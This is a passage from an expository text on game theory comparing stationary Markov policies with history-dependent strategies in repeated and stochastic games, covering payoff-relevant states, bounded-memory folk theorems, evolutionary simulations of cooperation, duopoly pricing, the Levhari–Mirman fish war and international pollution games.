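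For a broad class of games, Maskin and Tirole give a simpler test, in which β may depend on what the other players do in the current period. Suppose Row receives an extra 10 this period if Column cooperates. She still gains 2 by defecting if Column cooperates and 1 by defecting if he defects, so her decision is the same as before.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the coarsest grouping puts all histories in one group. If Column ignores the past, Row faces the same future after every history, apart from rescaling. A stationary Markov policy is then a fixed probability of cooperating, as it was when we declared that the game had one state.

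### A lamp that affects nothing

We can now add a lamp that both players can see. It starts off, turns on when either player defects, and stays on forever. It doesn't affect payoffs. A programmer would list two states, lamp off and lamp on, so "cooperate while the lamp is off and defect when it is on" is a stationary policy. The lamp stores the one bit that grim trigger needs, which is whether anyone has defected. Two players who follow this policy are therefore in a Markov perfect equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2, even if neither can remember anything.

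Maskin and Tirole's definition excludes this policy. If Column ignores the lamp, Row's actions have the same consequences whether it is on or off, so the coarsest grouping doesn't distinguish the two cases, and permanent defection is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. A finer grouping that distinguishes them is also consistent, because if Column watches the lamp, Row has a reason to watch it too. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", where each player "conditions on a particular variable only because others do the same", and they rule it out by choosing the coarsest grouping.

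Lerer and Peysakhovich follow the programmer's convention and define policies as maps from whatever states the game has. If the screen in Coins included a lamp that lit up when a player took a coin of the other player's colour, agents that see only the current screen would have the information they need to punish.

Money is a record of past conduct that counts as payoff-relevant. Lu and colleagues trained two agents that took turns deciding whether to help each other over 20-step episodes. Helping lowered the helper's reward by 1 and raised the other agent's by 100. When the state showed only the step number and whose turn it was, both agents learned never to help and earned 0. In another version, each agent started with one unit of money, which it could pay the other for help, and the state included both balances. These agents helped at every opportunity and earned 990 each.

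An agent with no money can't offer to pay, so the actions available depend on the agent's balance. Under Maskin and Tirole's first condition, balances that leave different actions available therefore belong to different states. The experiment is weak evidence for the power of records, though, because a contract obliged an agent to help once it had been paid. Without that obligation, a self-interested agent would take the money at the last step and refuse to help, since money is worthless when the game ends.

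### A lamp that costs a little

Suppose the lamp uses electricity and each player pays 0.01 per period while it is on. Rescaling can't remove this charge, because players who find the lamp off can still avoid it. For example, suppose δ = 0.9 and Row's partner always cooperates. If the lamp is already on, Row gains 2 by defecting once and 3.8 by defecting twice in a row, compared with always cooperating. If the lamp is off, her first defection also starts the charge, which costs her 0.09 in total, so the gains are 1.91 and 3.71. No single multiplier turns 2 and 3.8 into 1.91 and 3.71, so the lamp is now payoff-relevant.

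The charge would not have this effect if only first-period defections could light the lamp. From the second period on, players would either owe a fixed sum or not, whatever they did from then on, and the difference would change only β.

With the original lamp and the charge of 0.01, cooperating while the lamp is off is a Markov policy even in the strict sense. Two players who follow it are in equilibrium when 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5 + 0.99δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/4.01, about 0.499. The charge adds almost nothing to the incentive to cooperate. At δ = 0.9, a defector loses 18.09 in later periods, of which 18 comes from her partner's retaliation and 0.09 from the charge. Yet if we reduce the charge to zero, mutual cooperation is no longer a Markov perfect equilibrium. Paying the players 0.01 while the lamp is on would also make cooperation a Markov equilibrium, provided δ is at least about 0.501.

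Maskin and Tirole raise this objection themselves. They intend their definition to reflect the principle that minor causes should have minor effects, but concede that it does so "in a rather discontinuous way". They also note that when players always have at least three actions, almost any small change in payoffs makes every history payoff-relevant, so the Markov restriction excludes nothing.

Maskin and Tirole keep only those equilibria of the altered game that are close to Markov perfect equilibria of the original. Permanent defection meets this test because it remains an equilibrium when the lamp costs 0.01, but cooperation that depends on the lamp does not, because it lets a tiny charge determine everything the players do. The test is useful only if nearby equilibria exist, and they prove that this is true in almost all games with a finite horizon. In their counterexample, a player is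 exactly indifferent between two replies. The same kind of indifference made Lu and colleagues' two-period example of reciprocity fragile.

Once the lamp carries a charge, cooperation that depends on the lamp meets the definition of a Markov perfect equilibrium, and we can reject it only by invoking the principle that small causes have small effects. Someone who thinks players would naturally use a visible lamp to coordinate has little reason to accept that principle. The discontinuity is therefore a serious objection to classifying games by the definition alone, because nobody knows real payoffs precisely enough to say whether such a charge is zero. It is a weaker objection to using Markov equilibrium to exclude cooperation that rests on retaliation.

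### How much memory is enough

Players need to recall only one period to sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Under grim trigger as the table defines it, both players defect throughout a punishment, so they can always tell from the last period that the punishment is still on. Sustaining other payoffs can require players to recall more periods.

Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) proved in *Repeated games with one-memory* that policies that depend only on the previous period's actions are enough for the folk theorem when players are patient and have a rich set of actions. With two players, the proof also requires a punishment that works against both. Players can use small variations in their actions to encode a summary of the whole past in a single period. For example, a fisherman who would normally catch 10 tonnes might catch 10.01 during a punishment, and the others could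 tell from last year's catch what to do next.

With finitely many actions, players may not have enough distinct actions for such a code. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) report in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* that in some of these games, players cannot reach any efficient payoff with one period of recall, even when δ is close to 1. They also show that longer recall doesn't always help. Suppose Row and Column take turns exploiting each other, and any deviation leads to permanent defection. An automaton needs only three memory states for this, one for each player's turn and one for punishment. At the payoffs used here, the strategies are subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the player being exploited is indifferent between accepting it and deviating.

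If the players instead recall only the last M periods, the punishment is not credible, however large M is. Suppose the only departure they still recall happened in the oldest of those periods, and it would now be Row's turn to cooperate. The policy tells both players to defect forever. But if Row cooperates while Column defects, the departure drops out of memory and the periods they still recall look like normal turn-taking. Row loses 1 now and escapes the punishment, which is worthwhile if she is patient. If the policy is changed so that the players resume taking turns at this point, one of them has a reason to end the punishment one period earlier. Repeating the change eventually removes the punishment.

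Barlo and colleagues solve the problem with "signal sequences", which they compare to rituals. These are patterns of actions that the players repeat every so often to show which plan they are following. With more than two players, the patterns must also reveal who deviated. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), proves that sufficiently patient players with finite memory can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax calculated without randomization. If players can randomize in each period, the result also holds for the minmax calculated with randomization.

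The necessary length of recall depends on how close the players want to get to their target payoffs, but not on which payoffs they target. The policies also don't use the date, which would itself require unlimited memory to track. Mailath and Olszewski independently proved a similar theorem for three or more players, but the policies in their theorem do use the date.

These theorems assume that everyone sees every action. Barlo and colleagues describe a result by Cole and Kocherlakota for a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only a noisy public signal of the actions. For some parameters, if the players must use the same policy and can recall only finitely many periods, permanent defection is the only equilibrium at any discount factor. Unlimited recall allows other equilibria. Hörner and Olszewski proved a folk theorem with bounded memory under noise, but only with a rich set of signals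 and with policies that may differ between players.

### Two uses of memory

Memory that reveals hidden facts helps a player even against a stationary partner, as with the unreliable sensor described earlier. Lu and colleagues point out that memory used for reciprocity can matter even when everyone sees the whole state, but it doesn't help against a stationary partner. A grim trigger player would gain nothing from her bit, because the threat of punishment can't deter a partner who ignores the past.

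The two kinds of memory also differ in payoff relevance. A player who infers a hidden state can summarize her readings as probabilities, which change her expected rewards whatever the other players pay attention to. The lamp affects her expected rewards only if other players pay attention to it. Maskin and Tirole's 2001 definition covers only games in which everyone sees all past actions, but the same reasoning applies here.

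One record can serve both purposes. If Column plays tit-for-tat, he remembers Row's last move so he can reward or punish it, and she remembers it so she can predict what he will do. Garrido-Merchán points out that if she doesn't know which automaton he is using, her problem becomes partially observable, and his past moves are evidence of which one it is.

Ariel Rubinstein used such a case to criticize stationary policies in bargaining. If a player whose policy is to demand 50% of the surplus demands 60% for 17 periods in a row, the other player in a stationary equilibrium must still expect 50% next time. Maskin and Tirole reply that this describes a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences. The right concept for such a game lets players update their beliefs from what they see but still excludes threats based on irrelevant history.

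An agent that sees only one frame of an Atari game cannot tell which way the ball is moving or what its partner did earlier. Memory can provide both kinds of information, so if an agent cooperates more once it has memory, the reason may simply be that it plays the game better. Comparing agents with and without memory when both can see the ball's direction would rule out this explanation.

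## Games in which stationary policies do sustain cooperation

Stationary policies can sustain cooperation in some stochastic games. If a defection changes what everyone can earn later, a player may have good reason to cooperate even with a partner who remembers nothing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players who look only at the current state always defect, unless something like the lamp happens to record past play.

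### A good state and a bad state

Suppose two players start in a good state, where they play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They stay there as long as both cooperate. If either defects, they move to a bad state in the next period and never leave it. In the first variant, the players have no choices in the bad state, and each gets 0.5 per period.

If both players cooperate wherever they have a choice, each earns 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 5 now and 0.5 in every later period, a total of 5 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ 4/9. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 9.5.

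Neither player makes any threat here. In the repeated game, a partner could earn 5 per period from someone who always cooperates, but in this game two players who always cooperate are in a Markov perfect equilibrium. As in any Markov perfect equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating, even to a history-dependent policy.

If the bad state pays x per period instead of 0.5, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − x).

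| Payoff per period in the bad state | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | none |

With x = 1, the bad state has exactly the same consequences for a defector as grim trigger, and the threshold is the same.

In the second variant, the players do have a choice in the bad state, where they play a poorer prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 3, a reward of 2, a punishment of 0.5 and 0 for the exploited cooperator. Cooperating in both states is no longer an equilibrium. Once the players are in the bad state, their actions can't change the state again, so a player whose partner cooperates there gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and defecting doesn't reduce later payoffs.

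"Cooperate in the good state, defect in the bad state" is an equilibrium when δ is at least 4/9, the same threshold as before. Mutual defection in the bad state yields 0.5, as in the first variant, and neither player can gain by cooperating there alone. The policy resembles grim trigger, but the players don't need to remember the defection because the state records it. Unlike the lamp, this state affects payoffs directly, so it counts as a state even under Maskin and Tirole's strict definition.

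Both variants still have an equilibrium in which the players defect from the start. If Column defects in the good state, the players move to the bad state whatever Row does, so Row does better to defect and get 1 than to cooperate and get 0. In the first variant at δ = 0.9, Row does better to cooperate only if Column cooperates with a probability of at least about 0.61.

Learning agents can get stuck for this reason. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) examines a similar game, in which any defection leads to a state where both agents get zero whatever they do. The changing state can sustain cooperation once agents establish it, but agents that start close to defection may stay there. Some random exploration helps them escape.

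### Firms that take turns setting prices

Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988) analyses a more realistic case, in which the players have a choice in every state and can always return to cooperation. Two firms sell the same product and take turns setting prices, each of which lasts two periods. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally between the two if the prices are the same. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, which is bad for customers.

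When it is a firm's turn to set a price, the rival's standing price affects what the firm can earn this period, so that price is the payoff-relevant state. Earlier prices no longer affect profits. A Markov policy is therefore a rule for responding to each price the rival might have set.

In Maskin and Tirole's example, production costs nothing and the firms can charge 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 or 1. The total profits at these prices are proportional to 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0. The monopoly price is thus 1/2, and two firms that both charge it get 4.5 each per period. Both firms use this policy:

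| Rival's standing price | Firm's answer |
|---|---|
| **1/2 or more** | 1/2 |
| **1/3** | 1/6 |
| **1/6** | 1/6 with probability β, otherwise 1/2 |
| **0** | 1/2 |

Suppose both firms are charging 1/2 and one of them cuts its price to 1/3. It takes the whole market and earns 8 instead of 4.5. In the next period the rival cuts to 1/6, and the first firm earns nothing. One of the first firm's best replies is then to return to 1/2, which earns it nothing for another period, until the rival follows and both earn 4.5 again. Over the three periods, the first firm earns 8 instead of 13.5. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, cutting the price is worth 40.8 in total, compared with 45 for keeping it at 1/2.

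The rival's reply is credible because it is profitable. Cutting from 1/3 to 1/6 earns the rival 5 immediately, while raising its price to 1/2 would earn it nothing this period. The rival cuts its price to win back customers, so it doesn't need to know who started the price war. At 1/6, each firm wants the other to raise its price first, so that it can have the whole market for a period. The probability β = (5 + δ)/(5δ + 9δ²), which is about one half at δ = 0.9, makes each firm indifferent between waiting and raising its price. Maskin and Tirole state that these policies are an equilibrium for discount factors close to one. Checking every price cut and increase shows that δ ≥ 5/9 is enough.

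Economists call this a kinked demand curve equilibrium. A firm that raises its price loses all its customers because its rival doesn't follow, and a firm that cuts its price soon loses them because its rival undercuts it.

Many other prices can be stable in the same way. If the firms are patient and can adjust prices in small steps, the stable prices below the monopoly price are those that yield more than about four sevenths of the monopoly profit, and the stable prices above it are those that yield more than about two thirds. In other equilibria, prices never settle. The firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price, and then the cycle starts again. Even in these cycles, each firm averages at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit if both use the same policy.

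In this game, stationary policies permit cooperation and also rule out the competitive outcome, because a firm facing very low prices can always raise its own, wait for the rival to react, and then undercut the rival at a profit. If the firms set their prices simultaneously, there is no standing price to react to, and profits in a Markov perfect equilibrium are zero or close to it.

Given this contrast, Maskin and Tirole examined whether the result depends on assuming that firms take turns. They let firms choose when to set a price, with each price still binding for two periods, and showed that patient firms using the same policy end up taking turns. High prices also survive when the game has a known last period, provided it is far enough away, whereas cooperation based on grim trigger unravels.

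Maskin and Tirole also point out a weakness of threats like grim trigger. After a defection, both firms would gain from calling off the endless punishment, and if they expect to do so, the threat deters nobody. When firms are patient and price steps are fine, Maskin and Tirole's model has exactly one equilibrium with identical policies that avoids this problem, and it has the monopoly price. The problem does not arise in the first variant of the two-state game, because the players cannot leave the bad state even if they both want to.

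### Evolution in games with changing states

Players may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) simulated populations whose members copy successful policies. In their main two-player game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player a benefit of 2 in state 1 or 1.2 in state 2. The players are in state 1 if both cooperated in the previous round, and in state 2 otherwise.

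Each population has 100 members, who all play the game with one another. Future payoffs count as much as present ones, and players make the wrong move one time in a thousand. From time to time, a member compares her payoff with another member's and may copy that member's policy. The probability of copying rises with the difference in payoffs. Occasionally, a member tries a randomly chosen policy.

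These populations soon reached almost full cooperation. In two comparison games, one played entirely in state 1 and the other entirely in state 2, they mostly defected. Win-stay-lose-shift explains the difference. Under this strategy, a single defection is followed by a round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The table compares a defector's payoffs over these three rounds with what she would have earned by cooperating.

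| | Cooperating throughout | Defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing state** | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| **State 1 only** | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| **State 2 only** | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |

In the changing game, a defector loses her partner's cooperation for a round, and when cooperation resumes, it starts in the poorer state. For benefits b₁ and b₂ and a cost c, the same comparison gives the condition 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, while a game with a constant benefit b requires b ≥ 2c.

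Hilbe and colleagues conclude that cooperation can succeed in a stochastic game even if it fails in each of the separate games. "Fails" here means that cooperation rarely evolves, though the separate games can still have cooperative equilibria. Grim trigger is one in state 1 alone if δ ≥ 1/2, and in state 2 alone if δ ≥ 5/6. With state 1 alone, a single defection against win-stay-lose-shift breaks even, so a slightly larger benefit would make that policy stable there too. The changing state made the most difference when the benefit in state 1 was between 1.5 and 2.5.

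Cooperation depended heavily on the rules for changing state. Eight rules are possible when the number of cooperators in one round determines the state in the next. The populations spent most of their time in state 1 under six of these rules, but they cooperated a lot under only two. In both, mutual cooperation leads to state 1 and mutual defection leads to state 2.

Speed also mattered in a game with four players and five states. Players contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied and divided equally among them. The multiplier depends on how many players defected in the previous round.

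| Effect of defections | Multiplier after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 defections | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% |
| **Gradual** | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% |
| **Delayed** | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% |
| **None** | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 15% |

The players whose pool deteriorated immediately earned the most, even though they had the worst multipliers overall. They averaged 0.537 per round, compared with 0.089 for those whose pool never deteriorated.

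### Policies that use the state and policies that use past actions

These simulations are not evidence that stationary policies evolve, because the policies in them can depend on the last round's actions as well as the state. In the main two-player game, the state adds no information for players who remember the last round's actions, since they can work out the current state from those actions. Hilbe and colleagues prove in their supplement that such players lose nothing by ignoring the state. The state promotes cooperation in this game by changing the payoffs, and players keep track of defections by remembering the last round's actions.

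*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) considers learners who see only the state, in a game with the same rules. Both learners might use any one of four deterministic policies. A policy is stable if, in each state, the action it prescribes has a higher long-run value than the alternative. If players make no mistakes and the benefits exceed the cost, these values give the following conditions for stability.

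| Both players' policy | Equilibrium in general | With benefits of 2 and 1.2 and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in both states** | δ(b₁ − b₂) ≥ c | never |
| **Cooperate in state 1 only** | δ ≥ c/b₁ | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| **Cooperate in state 2 only** | never | never |
| **Defect in both states** | always | always |

A stationary policy can sustain cooperation in Hilbe and colleagues' main game. The policy, called "Only1" in their supplement, is to cooperate only in state 1. It amounts to grim trigger in this game because the players are in state 1 exactly when both have just cooperated.

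This policy cannot recover from mistakes. After one accidental defection, both players defect in state 2 until they both cooperate by accident in the same round. With one mistake per thousand moves, they leave state 1 about once in 500 rounds but return only about once in a million. Win-stay-lose-shift recovers within two rounds because its next move depends on whether one or both players defected. Both cases lead to state 2, so players who see only the state cannot tell them apart.

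Two other games in the supplement come closer to pure stationary cooperation. In the first, any defection ends the profitable part of the game forever with probability q. This is the first variant of the good-state and bad-state game with an uncertain transition. Unconditional cooperation holds out against unconditional defection if

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ × c/(b − c).

With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and δ = 0.999, stationary policies can sustain cooperation if each defection has a probability q of about one in a thousand of ending the game. Simulated populations cooperated more when q was larger, but accidental defections also ended more games, and average payoffs were highest when q was small.

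In the second game, a defection starts a time-out without payoffs, which ends with probability q each round. The players look only at whether they have just come out of a time-out. Unconditional cooperation can be stable if q ≤ (b − c)/c. A time-out lasts 1/q rounds on average, and the defector loses b − c in each. Her total loss must be at least the c she saved by defecting. Here too, populations can end up at either cooperation or defection, depending on where they start.

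### Whether players can see the state

What players know about the state can also affect whether they cooperate. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of evolutionary simulation to compare players who see the state with players who don't. Both groups remember the last round.

In one of their games, any defection in the good state moves the players to a poorer state for one round, after which they return to the good state whatever they do. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 1.8 in the good state or 1.3 in the poorer one. Players learned to cooperate when they could see the state and mostly defected when they couldn't. When players can't see the state, the best candidate for sustaining cooperation is win-stay-lose-shift. A player who defects once against it gets 1.8, 0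 and 0.8 over three rounds, a total of 2.6, which is more than the 2.4 from cooperating. Players who see the state can prolong the punishment. After a defection, they defect in the poorer state and again in the good state, and resume cooperation only when they are next in the poorer state. The defector then gets 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3 over four rounds, a total of 2.1, compared with 3.2 for cooperating.

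A small change in the rules reversed the result. If the players can leave the poorer state only when at least one of them cooperates, win-stay-lose-shift is stable among those who cannot see the state. Players who could see it still cooperated often, but somewhat less. They drifted towards more complicated policies that did about as well as win-stay-lose-shift, and defectors could invade some of these.

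Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 two-state games in which the current state and the number of cooperators determine the next state. When payoffs substantially influenced whom players copied, seeing the state made no difference in 21 games and increased cooperation in most of the others. Players who couldn't see it had a sizeable advantage in only two games. Every player in the study remembers the last round, so these results show what seeing the state adds to a short memory, but not how well players would do with the state alone.

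*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) examines populations in which each individual interacts with k neighbours. If the game never changes, evolution favours cooperators when b/c > k. If actions change the game, the condition becomes b/c > k − k′, where k′ measures the effect of those changes. Policies depend more on history in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025), where players adjust their policies using their opponents' accumulated past actions.

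### Three conditions on the state

Stationary policies can sustain cooperation only if the state can change when one player defects alone, because a partner who sees only the state will otherwise go on cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues' populations cooperated under two rules, one of which doesn't meet this condition. Under that rule, the players move to state 2 only after mutual defection, so a player could indefinitely exploit a partner who always cooperates in state 1. Win-stay-lose-shift works there because the partner remembers the defection and defects in the next round, which moves both players to state 2. The state need not change after every defection. In the first variant of the good-state and bad-state game at δ = 0.9, a 9% chance of moving to the bad state is enough to deter defection.

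The change must also last long enough. Suppose the players leave the bad state with probability r after each period there, and then cooperate again. A defector gains 2 at once and loses 2.5 in each period in the bad state, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 2/(4.5 − 2r). The threshold is 0.444 if the bad state is permanent (r = 0), 0.571 if r = 1/2, and 0.8 if the bad state always lasts one period (r = 1). A single period can be enough here because the loss in that period is larger than the gain from defecting. If the payoff in the bad state were 1 instead of 0.5, one period would not be enough, just as one period is not enough in the repeated game.

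Finally, equilibrium play in the new state must leave the deviator sufficiently worse off. The deviator's loss depends on what the players do there, not only on the payoffs available. In the second variant, the bad state deters defection when δ is at least 4/9 because the players defect there and get 0.5 each. If they could keep cooperating there and get 2 each, the threshold would rise to 2/3. The loss must also fall on the player who deviated. Hilbe and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player to defect alone receives the benefit b in every later round, while the other bears the cost c, whatever either of them does. The state records the defection and lasts forever, but the defector gains from it, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

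## What history adds when the state changes

In the standard model of a shared fishery, two boats overfish when each looks only at the current stock and takes a fixed share of it. This happens even though the stock reflects past overfishing and a smaller stock hurts both boats. Boats that also remember each other's catches can do as well as a single owner if they are patient enough.

### The fish war

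The model comes from Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, a paper prompted by international conflicts over fishing rights. Two boats share a stock of size x. Each year they choose catches c₁ and c₂, and each boat's reward is the logarithm of its own catch. The fish they leave in the water breed, and next year's stock is

(x − c₁ − c₂)^α,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5 by the next year. If nobody fishes, the stock settles at 1. As in Gitmez's fishery, where the remaining stock grows by a constant factor instead, one boat's catch affects the other only through the stock.

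Suppose the second boat always takes a share λ of the stock, and guess that a stock of x is worth A log x + B to the first boat. The first boat then chooses its catch c to maximize

log c + δ[αA log((1 − λ)x − c) + B].

The best catch is (1 − λ)x/(1 + αδA). Substituting it back shows that the guess is right if A = 1 + αδA, so A = 1/(1 − αδ). The best catch is therefore

c = (1 − αδ)(1 − λ)x.

A boat should take a share 1 − αδ of whatever the other boat leaves. If both do this, each takes a share λ of the stock, where λ = (1 − αδ)(1 − λ), so λ = (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ). They leave a share αδ/(2 − αδ) in the water. These policies are a Markov perfect equilibrium, called linear because each catch is proportional to the stock.

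A single owner corresponds to λ = 0 and leaves a share αδ. Two boats that maximize the sum of their rewards leave the same share and split the catch equally. The table compares the two outcomes at α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

| | Joint optimum | Linear Markov equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Share left in the water** | 45% | 29% |
| **Share taken by each boat** | 27.5% | 35.5% |
| **Long-run stock** | 0.45 | 0.29 |
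| **Long-run yearly catch per boat** | 0.124 | 0.103 |

In the Markov equilibrium, the boats take a larger share of the stock each year than in the joint optimum. They catch more in the first years, but this leaves a smaller stock, and they eventually catch less. Even counting the larger early catches, moving to the joint optimum is worth as much to each boat as an 11% larger catch every year, whatever the starting stock.

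### Why the boats overfish

In the linear equilibrium, the second boat takes 35.5% of every extra fish in next year's stock, so if the first boat holds back, much of what it saves goes to its rival. If it overfishes, its rival catches less the following year, which softens the damage. The rival can detect the overfishing from the stock, but it responds in a way that rewards the first boat. To deter overfishing, the rival would have to catch more when the stock was low.

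Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, isolate the effect of a rival's response to the stock by removing that response. If each boat commits at the start to a fixed catch for every future year, whatever happens to the stock, the equilibrium is the joint optimum. Because its rival's catches no longer vary with the stock, a boat keeps the full benefit of any fish it saves and bears the full loss from any it takes too soon, just as a single owner would.

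Fishers who ignore the stock thus do better than fishers who watch it. Amir and Nannerup call the relation between information and efficiency U-shaped, because fishers who remember the whole history can also reach the optimum. They suggest that regulators could ask fishers to submit catch plans and then hold them to those plans. The result holds only if fishers affect each other solely through the stock, so it would fail if their catches also affected the price of fish.

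The boats must also commit to their plans. At the long-run stock of 0.45, they plan to catch a combined 0.2475 a year, which keeps the stock constant. But if somebody overfishes even slightly and the boats then stick to the plan, the stock shrinks faster and faster until it is gone. Both boats would want to revise their plans long before that. Amir and Nannerup call the equilibrium subgame perfect, but this is true only in the weaker sense that nobody wants to revise the plan while everyone is following it.

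### Returning to the Markov equilibrium as a threat

Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let each boat's catch depend on the other's past catches. The boats agree to fish at the joint optimum, and if either deviates, both switch permanently to the linear Markov equilibrium. The threat is credible because the linear policies are best replies to each other at every stock level. This is grim trigger, with the Markov equilibrium in place of mutual defection.

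If one boat cheats while its rival takes the agreed share (1 − αδ)/2 of the stock, the cheating boat's best catch is a share 1 − αδ of the remaining (1 + αδ)/2. At α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the cheating boat takes 40% of the stock instead of 27.5%. From the next year, both boats fish as in the Markov equilibrium, starting from a smaller stock.

We can compare the cheat's prospects with an honest boat's by measuring each one's discounted average yearly reward relative to what a single owner would earn from the same stock.

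| | Relative reward | At α = 0.5, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the agreement** | −log 2 | −0.693 |
| **Cheat, then Markov equilibrium** | [(1 − δ) log((1 + αδ)/2) − δ log(2 − αδ)]/(1 − αδ) | −0.776 |
| **Markov equilibrium throughout** | −log(2 − αδ)/(1 − αδ) | −0.797 |

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

δ log(2 − αδ) − (1 − δ) log(1 + αδ) − δ(1 − α) log 2 ≥ 0.

At α = 0.5, this condition holds when δ is about 0.551 or higher. (Amir and Nannerup print log(1 − αδ) in the second term, a misprint that would make the condition hold at every δ.) The threshold falls from about 0.61 when α is close to 0 to exactly 1/2 when α = 1. The case α = 1 also covers Gitmez's fishery, because a constant growth factor adds the same amount to the logarithm of every future stock.

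With logarithmic rewards and this growth rule, cheating is equally tempting at every stock, since the size of the stock cancels out of the comparison. In other models of a jointly owned stock, trigger policies can sustain the efficient path only once the stock has reached a certain level. Players who start just below that level may have to follow an inefficient path until the stock has grown enough for them to switch to the efficient one.

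The threat also limits how unequal an agreement can be. At α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the boats can share the efficient catch unequally, but a boat that got less than 46% of it would do better to cheat and accept the Markov equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, very patient players could sustain much more unequal agreements, because the threat left the player with the worse deal almost nothing to gain by refusing.

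Harsher threats would support more agreements. In the general form of this construction, from the first version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper, players respond to a deviation by switching to the worst Markov equilibrium available from the next state. In the fishery, that could be an equilibrium where both boats try to grab the whole stock. If each boat expects the other to do this, holding back saves no fish, so grabbing everything is a best reply. An empty sea is infinitely bad under logarithmic rewards, so this threat would sustain the joint optimum at any positive δ. Amir and Nannerup exclude this equilibrium by considering only policies whose combined catches never exceed the stock.

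The threat to fish a stock to extinction is hard to rely on. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* notes that this punishment is credible in models where payoffs do not depend on the stock, because catching the last fish is still profitable. In many real fisheries, fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarcer, so boats would stop before the stock was gone.

Maskin and Tirole's objection to grim trigger applies even to the milder threat, since both boats would gain by calling off the punishment. Cave therefore also studied agreements that hold up even if the boats can renegotiate. He concluded that threats can still make both boats better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much they can cooperate.

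### Building the threat into the stock

Some stationary policies may do better than the linear equilibrium. At the efficient long-run stock of 0.45, any fall in the stock means that somebody has overfished. The boats could each take 27.5% whenever the stock is at least 0.45, and 35.5% whenever it is lower. This policy is stationary, and it closely resembles Cave's trigger.

At α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, this policy isn't an equilibrium. Suppose the stock is just below 0.45. Under the policy, each boat should catch about 0.160, but either boat can bring the stock back to 0.45 on its own by catching only 0.088. This lowers its reward this year by 0.60 but raises the discounted value of its later rewards by 1.29, so it would rather restore the stock and cooperation than carry out the punishment. In Cave's version, restoring the stock doesn't restore cooperation, because the boats still remember the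 deviation.

A stock trigger can work if no player can reverse the damage alone, or if none wants to. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterized all the Markov perfect equilibria of a class of games like Levhari and Mirman's. In some of these equilibria, players leave more of the resource than is efficient. But Dutta and Sundaram also proved that every Markov perfect equilibrium in their class gives lower payoffs than the optimum, so there is always room for history-dependent policies to improve on it.

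History can add very little when policies that depend only on the current state already come close to efficiency. For a standard renewable resource that grows fast enough, *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that infinitely many Markov perfect equilibria exist, all of which lead to overexploitation. But for any number of periods, one of these equilibria keeps the stock as close as we like to the efficient level for at least that long.

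Pollution poses the same problem, except that players add to a harmful stock instead of taking from a useful one. Dockner and Van Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, studied two countries that choose their emissions continuously. In the linear Markov equilibrium, each country emits less when the stock is higher. If one country cuts its emissions, the stock is lower and the other emits more, just as a boat that catches less leaves more fish for its rival.

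Dockner and Van Long then looked for nonlinear policies. Suppose a country's benefit from emitting E is E − E²/2, its damage from a stock of P is P²/2, the stock decays at rate 1, and the discount rate is 0.1. Their formulas then give an efficient long-run stock of 0.43 and a linear equilibrium stock of 0.83. With nonlinear policies, the countries can hold the stock at any level down to about 0.46. In the linear equilibrium, a country's emissions fall by 0.33 for each extra unit of the stock. In the best nonlinear equilibria, they rise by almost 0.5, so each country knows that polluting more will lead the other to do the same. As the discount rate approaches zero, the lowest sustainable stock approaches the efficient one.

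However, these policies are defined only for some levels of the stock. If one country pushed the stock outside that range, the policies would not specify what the other should do, so it is doubtful whether they are an equilibrium. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, solve this problem by allowing policies in which emissions change abruptly when the stock crosses some level. The resulting policies cover every level of the stock.

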